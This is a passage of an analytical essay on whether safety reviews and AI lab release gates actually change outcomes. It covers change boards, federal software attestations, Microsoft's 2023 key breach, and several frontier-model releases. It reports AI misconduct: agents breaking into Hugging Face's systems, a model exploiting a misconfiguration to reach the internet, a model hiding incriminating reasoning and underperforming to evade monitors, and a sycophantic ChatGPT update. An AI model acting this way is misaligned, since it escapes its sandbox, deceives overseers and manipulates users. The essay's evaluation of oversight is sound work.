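cost of one review / (share of unsafe items × share the review catches)

In the example above, 10% of items are unsafe. If reviewing an ordinary software change costs $500 in staff time and delay, the careful board spends about $8,300 for each failure it prevents, and the careless board spends $50,000. Neither board is worth having if undoing a failed change costs $2,000. If reviewing a major model costs $10 million, mostly from delay, the careful review costs about $170 million per failure prevented and the careless one costs $1 billion. Both could be worth it if the failure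 were an attack that killed thousands of people, but only the careful review would make sense for a harm of $500 million.

These figures are invented, and they don't account for false alarms or for the harm a poor review can do by making people feel safe. If a lab drops other precautions because of an approval, a careless review may be worse than none.

DORA accepts part of this argument. It recommends that boards stop approving individual changes but keep a say in important business decisions, such as how much risk to accept to reach the market sooner. Releasing a powerful model is a decision of this kind.

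Much of a lab's day-to-day work, such as small adjustments to filters and to the instructions a model receives, is closer to what DORA studied. For these changes, DORA recommends review by a colleague, automated tests and quick detection of failures. It also warns against sending every change through the same process, which leaves reviewers less time for the risky ones. A lab would have to sort its changes carefully, since a small edit to a filter against biological weapons could do more harm than a large change to the design of a chat window.

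DORA's warning about large releases may also apply to models, because a slow safety check, like a long waiting period, encourages a lab to submit fewer models with bigger changes in each. The FCA found a higher incident rate for major changes, which is consistent with that warning, although major changes are also harder to get right.

### A signature for the US government

In 2020 attackers reached US government networks by hiding malicious code in updates to software from the company SolarWinds. In response, a May 2021 executive order directed officials to write guidance on secure development. Agencies were then to buy software only from suppliers that attested to following it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the attestation form that eventually followed was meant to give the government a standard way to evaluate its software suppliers.

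The form took almost three years to arrive. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to collect attestations based on NIST's guidance. It clarified which suppliers had to sign in 2023 and released a common form for all agencies in March 2024, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. If a supplier could not sign, the agency could ask OMB for more time and keep using the product.

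In a January 2025 executive order, the Biden administration acknowledged that some suppliers committed to security practices but still failed to fix well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities (Federal Register, 2025). The administration planned to have suppliers submit evidence with their attestations. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would check that every attestation was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The White House's cyber director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

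None of this took effect. In June 2025 an order from President Trump removed the requirement to submit attestations and evidence to CISA, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*. The forms themselves were still required for another seven months, until OMB's director cancelled them in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what to ask of suppliers.

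SAFECode, a software industry group led by Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's SDL, disagreed about the burden. A supplier only had to state that it followed the selected practices, without writing a document to prove it. Any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. The common form also gave suppliers one set of practices to follow and agencies one baseline to rely on. If each agency now writes its own requirements, SAFECode expects suppliers to spend more time on paperwork and less on security.

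SAFECode is probably right about the burden on large suppliers. A supplier that sells to 20 agencies could now face 20 questionnaires instead of one form. But the form was easy for these companies because it asked for things they already did, so it can hardly have made their software much safer. Any benefit would have come from suppliers that improved their practices so they could sign honestly, and neither SAFECode nor Vought offers evidence of how many did.

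Vought's word "unproven" is therefore fair, but it applies equally to the claim that the forms drew money away from real security. The sample checks could have answered part of the question by finding false attestations. If one in ten was false and the evidence was good enough to expose it, a random sample of 50 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The checks could not have shown whether the practices themselves helped. But the government removed the checks before the rest of the scheme, so nobody was going to verify the signed forms.

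### How Microsoft lost its way

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government got into the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

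When someone signs in to Microsoft's e-mail service, the company issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had a signing key from 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let the hackers into organisations' accounts too.

Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft did this by hand for its consumer system and planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But that year it linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped replacing the keys altogether. It had not yet automated the work and had no alert to warn staff about aging keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

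Replacing keys protected customers, but the outage it caused was much easier to see than the attacks it might have prevented. The company could reasonably have paused the work for a few weeks, but it made the mistake of leaving the pause open-ended with no other protection in place.

Most of the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings concern how Microsoft ran its services, including how it handled its keys, its logs and the laptop of an engineer from a company it had bought. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) was developed for products that a team finishes and ships, so a good review before release would not have helped much with a key that stayed in use for seven years. The flaw in how Microsoft checked passes is closer to what an SDL should catch, because a team building a threat model could have asked what would happen if a consumer key signed a pass for an organisation's account.

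The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal security rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens. A cloud company could therefore comply with the rules and still be vulnerable to this attack.

Hindsight explains only part of the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft. Almost any company looks careless when investigators spend months on its worst failure, and the Board concedes that each mistake might be understandable by itself. Its comparison with other cloud companies is more persuasive, because they had seen the danger in advance and adopted protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its sign-in system after a 2009 attack that investigators blame on the same group of hackers. It replaced keys automatically where it could and recorded many of the passes it issued, which makes forgeries easier to spot.

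Microsoft also failed to detect the intrusion. State Department staff noticed it through an alert they had written, using logs available only with a more expensive licence. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon realised it had no evidence that the key had been where the explanation said, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. In the meantime, customers had to judge their own risk using an explanation that Microsoft knew it had no evidence for.

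The Cyber Safety Review Board quotes Gates's 2002 memo and says Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It recommends that the company consider putting new features aside until it has made substantial security improvements, much as the Windows division did in 2002.

Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, replaced others, fixed the flaw and improved its monitoring within weeks of discovering the attack. In November 2023 it announced a company-wide programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Two months later it disclosed that another group, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, had broken into sensitive corporate e-mail accounts. The group also reached some of Microsoft's source code. This second breach suggests that the problems went beyond one key, though it doesn't show that the new programme failed, since two months is too short to rebuild old systems.

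Microsoft has continued to expand the SDL since then, and extended it to AI in February 2026. The number of new requirements is a poor measure of whether the company has recovered, because it already had a long list in 2023. Better measures would be the age of its oldest signing key, the share of keys it replaces automatically, and how often it discovers an intrusion before a customer does.

### Signs that a check has become a ritual

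These cases suggest some warning signs that an outsider, or a worried employee, could look for. Each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever refuses or changes anything | Teams fix problems before the review | Differences between early and final versions |
| The criteria move after the results arrive | The old criteria were wrong | Whether the result would have passed under the old criteria |
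| The people under review write all the evidence | They know the product best | Whether anyone else checks a sample |
| Nobody compares predictions with later incidents | There are too few incidents | Whether the predictions were precise enough to be wrong |
| A paused check has no restart date | The check was doing harm | Whether someone has to renew the pause, and what replaces the check |

The second sign needs the most care, because a rule that never changes can also become a formality. DORA and the Cyber Safety Review Board both want organisations to keep improving their rules. A company can change its rules honestly if it publishes the old and new criteria together, applies both to the result and explains any difference. If a product fails under the old criteria and passes under the new ones, someone other than its developers should approve the change.

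Self-written evidence is unavoidable to some extent. Microsoft's product teams wrote their own threat models under the SDL, and nobody else could have done it as well. The federal attestations had a more serious problem, since the supplier wrote the only evidence and the government had no plan to look behind it. (Outside audit is one remedy, but a company can also use staff from another team.)

A company can test a review directly by mixing items it knows to be unsafe with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish the careful board in the example from the careless one, which no approval rate could do. An AI lab could train a model to have a hidden fault and send it through the usual tests, as long as it made sure nobody could release the model by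 accident. The planted faults should resemble real ones, and reviewers shouldn't know when to expect them.

Comparing predictions with later events takes less work, because it mostly requires keeping records. Suppose reviewers give each of 200 changes a 1% chance of causing an incident. If they are right, about two changes should cause one. If 12 do, the ratings are far too optimistic, even if every reviewer was honest and thorough. If none do, the ratings may be right or somewhat too cautious, and the company needs more data to tell which.

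A lab can test its reviewers' forecasts on events that are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes. It cannot wait for 200 major releases, or for enough catastrophes, to test forecasts of catastrophe directly. Before a release, reviewers could estimate how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will report in the first month, how many harmless requests the filters will block, and how often monitoring will catch the model working around a control. If these estimates are usually far too low, the lab has reason to doubt the same reviewers when they say a disaster is very unlikely.

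## Have release gates at AI labs changed what was released?

Release gates have changed what AI labs released, mostly by adding protections, narrowing access or delaying a launch by a few weeks. No lab in the cases below scrapped a finished model. The decisions also did not always follow from the labs' written rules. Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 probably began before the cybersecurity rating that seems to explain it.

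### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

In early 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 2 was the baseline, and level 3 added defences against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model's weights. A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needed level 3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below that threshold.

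Opus 4 fell into this gap. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside red teamers also found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, tested at about the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had still not decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

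Anthropic filtered the model's inputs and outputs, at first only for biological weapons, and offered exemptions to vetted users. It also applied more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy the large weight files unnoticed. Testers still found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic identified fixes for them.

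Anthropic calls the level 3 protections a precaution, and it had planned since Sonnet 3.7 to apply them to its next top model. But by its own summary of the rule, an unclear test result was enough to require them. That was a good feature of the rule, because tests of dangerous abilities are often unclear, and a lab that has to act only on proof of danger can usually find a reason to doubt the evidence.

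Anthropic still released Opus 4, but the gate gave it a deadline for building protections. In February 2026 Anthropic credited the policy with pushing it to develop better filters at a reasonable cost. It had reserved the right to return Opus 4 to level 2 protections if further tests cleared the model. Instead, Anthropic kept improving the level 3 protections, which are now the minimum it promises for models that cross its weapons thresholds.

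### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had replaced that policy, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final determination, concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic nevertheless gave the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. According to a footnote in its system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, for which the policy had no threshold. The largest change to a release in Anthropic's record so far therefore came from people who looked at the test results and worried about a risk the policy didn't cover.

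Some people doubted Anthropic's motive for restricting Claude Mythos. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion of whether the danger was hype or marketing, in which commenters recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, defended the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, pointing out that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is a strong argument because the companies that maintain those products can check the findings, although it doesn't rule out that Anthropic also welcomed the publicity.

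The restriction is still partly in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In June it gave the public a version with extra safeguards, and it has since kept offering Fable to everyone and Mythos to vetted users. The public therefore waited about two months for most of the model's abilities and still does not have the most dangerous ones.

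Anthropic's tests also had weaknesses, according to its own system card. The model got top marks on many of the most objective tests, which left the assessors relying on trends and staff opinions. They also found oversights late in the process that had put them at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. They held their conclusion about whether it had sped up AI research "with less confidence than for any prior model". A gate that relies on such judgements can still work, but its success depends heavily on who makes them.

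### OpenAI's pause before Astra

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches "Critical". Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had also committed the company to pause development at that level while it worked out further protections.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability for Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

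During a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI (not including Astra) had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

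OpenAI gave both the break-in and the rating as reasons for slowing down, but the rating can hardly have started the two-week pause, because OpenAI was already writing about the pause in the past tense 11 days after it announced the rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing research to improve security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. The rating probably did more to extend the restrictions on Astra than to begin them.

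The changes were burdensome, and OpenAI could have done less if it only wanted to look careful. It isolated risky work from the internet and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, including during training. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

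OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The public release came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so it is unclear how much later this was than planned.

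Some of the evidence for releasing Astra was encouraging. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests imitating the Hugging Face incident, Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Because these tests copied a failure OpenAI already knew about, they show that it had probably dealt with that failure, but they are weaker evidence that Astra would avoid new ones.

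OpenAI released Astra despite evidence that the model was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. Monitoring, one of the main protections, had therefore become less reliable just as OpenAI began to depend on it more. OpenAI reasoned that the release was still justified because Astra broke fewer rules in the first place.

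Later in September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had resumed by 24 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post. The August work had evidently left at least one way for a model to reach the internet, but the second pause is some evidence that the first was not only for show.

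### The update that testers thought was slightly off

The best-documented failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's release process at the time. An update went through automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small share of users. Only the safety tests could block a launch, and they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the danger for some time.

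The automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the update, but some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

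The trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now thinks helped cause the problem, and it then judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win users' approval would therefore do well in the trial. The testers were the only check that didn't rely on such ratings, but OpenAI hadn't given them the power to stop the launch.

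It is easier to side with the testers now than it was before the launch. OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they objected to most updates, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. A lab could measure how reliable testers' doubts are by recording them before each launch and checking later which ones were justified.

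OpenAI changed its rules within days. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user trial looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. By September 2026, a model like Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, so at least one check on behaviour can now block a model, which the testers could not do.

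OpenAI also concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. Each adjustment in the April update had looked harmless alone, but together they seem to have caused the trouble. A lab can still give small changes a lighter review, as DORA recommends for software, but it should test the finished combination as a new model.

### What did the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex mean?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

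OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked this ability, but OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect ones.

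OpenAI may have read its own rule correctly, but the timing is a problem because it explained the unclear rule in the same document that announced the release, when it had a strong interest in the answer. It also treated doubt differently from Anthropic, which added protections to Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. OpenAI could not definitively measure its model's independence, but concluded from indirect tests that it could leave the protections out.

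The dispute mattered legally because a California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks. The state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Late system cards and shorter tests

People deciding whether to use a model at launch cannot consult a system card that comes out weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

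A lab that publishes a system card late may have finished its tests before launch and been slow to write them up. But outsiders can't tell at launch whether it did, and a lab with no publication deadline has less reason to finish on time. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it wasn't a frontier model, but OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test models from months to days. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. But automation does little to shorten trials with human participants or tasks that take a model a week. Four months after the report, METR had four weeks with GPT-5, so testing time did not simply keep falling.

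System cards can also change after publication. The dated changelog in the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI (2026) noted updated alignment tests on 22 September and added an appendix a week later on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Dating changes is good practice because a reader could otherwise mistake a test done in September for one that informed the release.

### When labs rewrote the rules

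OpenAI overhauled its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, reducing its scale to two levels, High and Critical, and no longer tracking persuasion as a severe risk. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. It also pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. This part of the framework was at issue ten months later with GPT-5.3-Codex.

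Anthropic's revision of February 2026 caused a bigger dispute. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research group, compare the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and the new one does not. Anthropic had also promised to protect its model weights against theft by governments, but now only recommends this to the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. It did not lower any existing protection.

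Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the planned protections might also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

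Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very expensive protections or even a pause, so staff had a motive to find that it had not. Microsoft's reviewers faced the same problem when they rechecked bugs that had lost their security label. But Microsoft responded by having people from outside the team look again, rather than by making the label matter less.

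The critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic executive had said, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

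Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, while the 2024 version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still thought it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

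Later events give some support to both sides. OpenAI paused training in August without waiting for anyone else, and a few weeks later it still released the most capable model it had ever made widely available. A short pause was evidently manageable, which weakens the argument that a lab cannot act alone, but this is little evidence about a year-long pause. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview six weeks after dropping its promise, and in November it paused the release of new advanced models although no rule required it to.

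Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff. The timing is awkward, but it does not show that Anthropic changed the rules to suit the model, because the company had surely been working on the text for some time. It matters more whether the model would also have passed under the old rules. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic working remotely. The new threshold is much higher: a model must be able to compress two years of progress into one. A model could cross the first and stay well below the second, and Anthropic would then no longer have to publish the detailed safety argument that the old threshold required. It did publish a separate assessment of misalignment risk for Mythos Preview, which probably includes some of the same material.

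OpenAI will face the same question. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, as its models approached or reached the highest thresholds. The additions it has announced are stricter than the existing rules, but OpenAI should also publish what the old text would have required of Astra and later models, so that readers can check whether the rewrite removed anything important.

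### Are the gates a ritual?

| Case | What the lab knew before release | What the lab changed | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, uneasy testers | Nothing until after launch | No rule covered it |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Added filters and security | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber risk, independence judged low | Left out the disputed safeguards | Disputed |
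| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional hacking ability | Restricted it to partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber risk | Delayed it, added monitoring, limited hacking abilities | Partly |

These gates are more than a formality by the standards of software approval boards. In three of the five cases, the lab made a real sacrifice to change the release. Both companies have also published embarrassing evidence against their own decisions, which people rarely record when a review is only a formality. This evidence includes the testers' ignored doubts and the decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor its models.

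The most worrying sign is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised or reinterpreted their rules close to a release that the change affected or might have affected. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy on 14 May 2025, days before it launched Opus 4. Each change may have had a good reason, and Anthropic's revisions are at least public and dated. But if a company can redefine a threshold as a model approaches it, the threshold works more like a forecast of what the company will do than a limit on it.

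Labs still produce most of the evidence themselves. Outside experts tested Opus 4 for weapons knowledge and Mythos Preview for several kinds of danger. Anthropic included their findings in its assessments, but it decided what they meant for each release.

The gates seem to work best when the lab has a rule for handling unclear results, as with Opus 4, or when the danger is so obvious that staff act without a rule, as with Mythos Preview. They worked worst with GPT-4o, where the warning was vague, the numbers looked good and no rule gave the people with doubts any power over the release.

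### What the public record cannot show

Outsiders cannot see refusals that stay inside a lab. OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them into an update, and some of those presumably fail. A lab may also abandon a model during training because early results look bad, or a team may never propose a product because it expects reviewers to reject it. If gates work mainly by discouraging bad proposals, the public cases will understate their effect.

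Publicity distorts the record in the other direction, because a lab has good reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible and little reason to announce that it overruled its own testers. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o case only after users noticed the problem, and they could notice it because flattery is visible to anyone who uses the product. If a filter against biological weapons failed, the only people to see it might be those trying to get past it. Harmless-looking failures are therefore probably overrepresented among the known ones.

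The hardest question is what would have happened without a gate. No known attack with biological weapons has been traced to Opus 4, but that would probably be true without the extra filters too. If an unprotected model led to one such attack every 20 years on average, the chance of no attack would still be about 95% in any one year and 78% over five years. A few years without an attack would therefore be likely whether the filters were preventing a disaster or doing almost nothing.

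Researchers have a slightly better chance of measuring the effect of delaying Mythos Preview's public release, because software flaws are common enough to count. Its partners had about two months to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public got a version with extra blocks. If they recorded the date of each fix, researchers could check how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit, and how many systems already had the patch by then. That would give a rough estimate of how much the delay helped, although some of the flaws would have been found anyway.

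## Who should check that the checks were done?

A company can have its own staff or outsiders check that its developers did the required safety work. Insiders can see a problem early enough to change the product, while outsiders are freer to report a failure that the company would prefer to keep quiet. Outside checks on software have a mixed record, partly because the company being examined usually chose and paid the examiner. Most outside checks on AI labs are still voluntary, and hardly any outsider can stop a release.

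### A team inside the company

Lipner and Howard thought a company should build its central security team from its own staff, perhaps with consultants to help train them. The team had to be available throughout design and development, and the company had to be able to trust it with sensitive technical and business information. It also needed support from top management, since product groups with deadlines have little reason to welcome extra work.

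An outsider would struggle to do this job. Microsoft's advisors joined projects at the planning stage, so they could question a feature before anyone wrote it. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release, by which time OpenAI had already made most of the important choices. Developers are also more likely to show an unfinished design to a colleague than to someone who may publish a report about it.

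An internal team's weakness is that it answers to the same executives who set the release date. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times found OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Company e-mails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without suitable security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI's staff had the expertise to see the danger but no way to take their concerns past the people who disagreed with them.

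### Certificates for software products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products, used mainly by governments when they buy technology. The maker writes a document that states what the product protects, against whom and in which configuration, then hires a licensed laboratory to check the product against it. The laboratory reads designs and manuals, runs tests and, at the higher levels, examines source code. A government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, usually with a public report.

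The testing laboratory may see a great deal, but the product's maker has a large say in what the laboratory looks for. In October 2002, Windows 2000 was certified at the fourth of seven levels. The requirements it met were written for systems whose users were not hostile and whose attackers would make only casual attempts. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but customers could learn little from it about how the system would cope with the attackers they faced.

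A certificate also covers only one version of a product in one configuration. A product with a security fix installed may no longer match the certified version, so a strict buyer may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. AI labs would have this problem every time they adjusted a filter.

Even demanding evaluations can miss serious flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers secret keys from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. An attacker needs physical access to the device and specialist equipment, but these chips are designed partly to resist such attacks.

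The evaluations may have caught many other flaws. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that they had led makers to fix problems, but that the American programme had no measures of its effectiveness. Without such measures, nobody could say whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

### A yearly check on payment cards

Card companies require businesses that handle card numbers to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. Many small businesses assess their own compliance with a questionnaire. The largest normally have a yearly assessment, often by an outside assessor whom they choose and pay. The assessor interviews staff, reads policies and inspects a sample of systems. The report goes to the business's bank or the card companies, and the public doesn't see it.

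The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. By late November, thieves were copying card numbers from its tills, and they took about 40 million.

Verizon, which both sells these assessments and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that no company it had investigated in ten years had been fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it appears. Verizon also found that only 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, so even if compliance had no effect on security, about 71% of breached companies would have been out of compliance. Investigators who know a breach happened also search harder than an assessor on a yearly visit, and the standard has enough detailed requirements that they can usually find one the company missed.

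The 29% figure is more useful than the claim about breaches because it shows how quickly a pass goes out of date. Labs can replace a model within weeks, so a yearly audit might never examine a particular model while customers are using it. The audit could still examine the lab's process for approving each model.

### When someone else pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later paid auditors more for being accurate.

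Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so payment may explain only part of the result. Someone else can also check whether a pollution reading is correct, but there is no correct reading for "acceptable risk". The comparison is still fair for much of an AI audit, which would concern plain facts such as whether a lab ran a test before release and reported the result correctly.

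### What outsiders can do at AI labs

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Can they stop a release? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who work with labs | Whatever the lab gives them access to | No | Depends on the agreement |
| US government review | Mainly models with strong hacking abilities | No | Very little |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing compulsory before release | No, but the state can seek fines | Safety framework and a report on each model |
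| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | No, but the state can seek fines | Summary and redacted audit report |
| EU code of practice | The lab's report on each model, and usually the model itself | Not beforehand, but the EU can order a withdrawal | Summaries, where needed |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | No | No report promised |

Evaluators such as METR depend on labs even when they don't charge a fee. According to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR is unlikely to have profited from that spending, but an investigator that can't afford the work alone can only investigate companies that agree to it.

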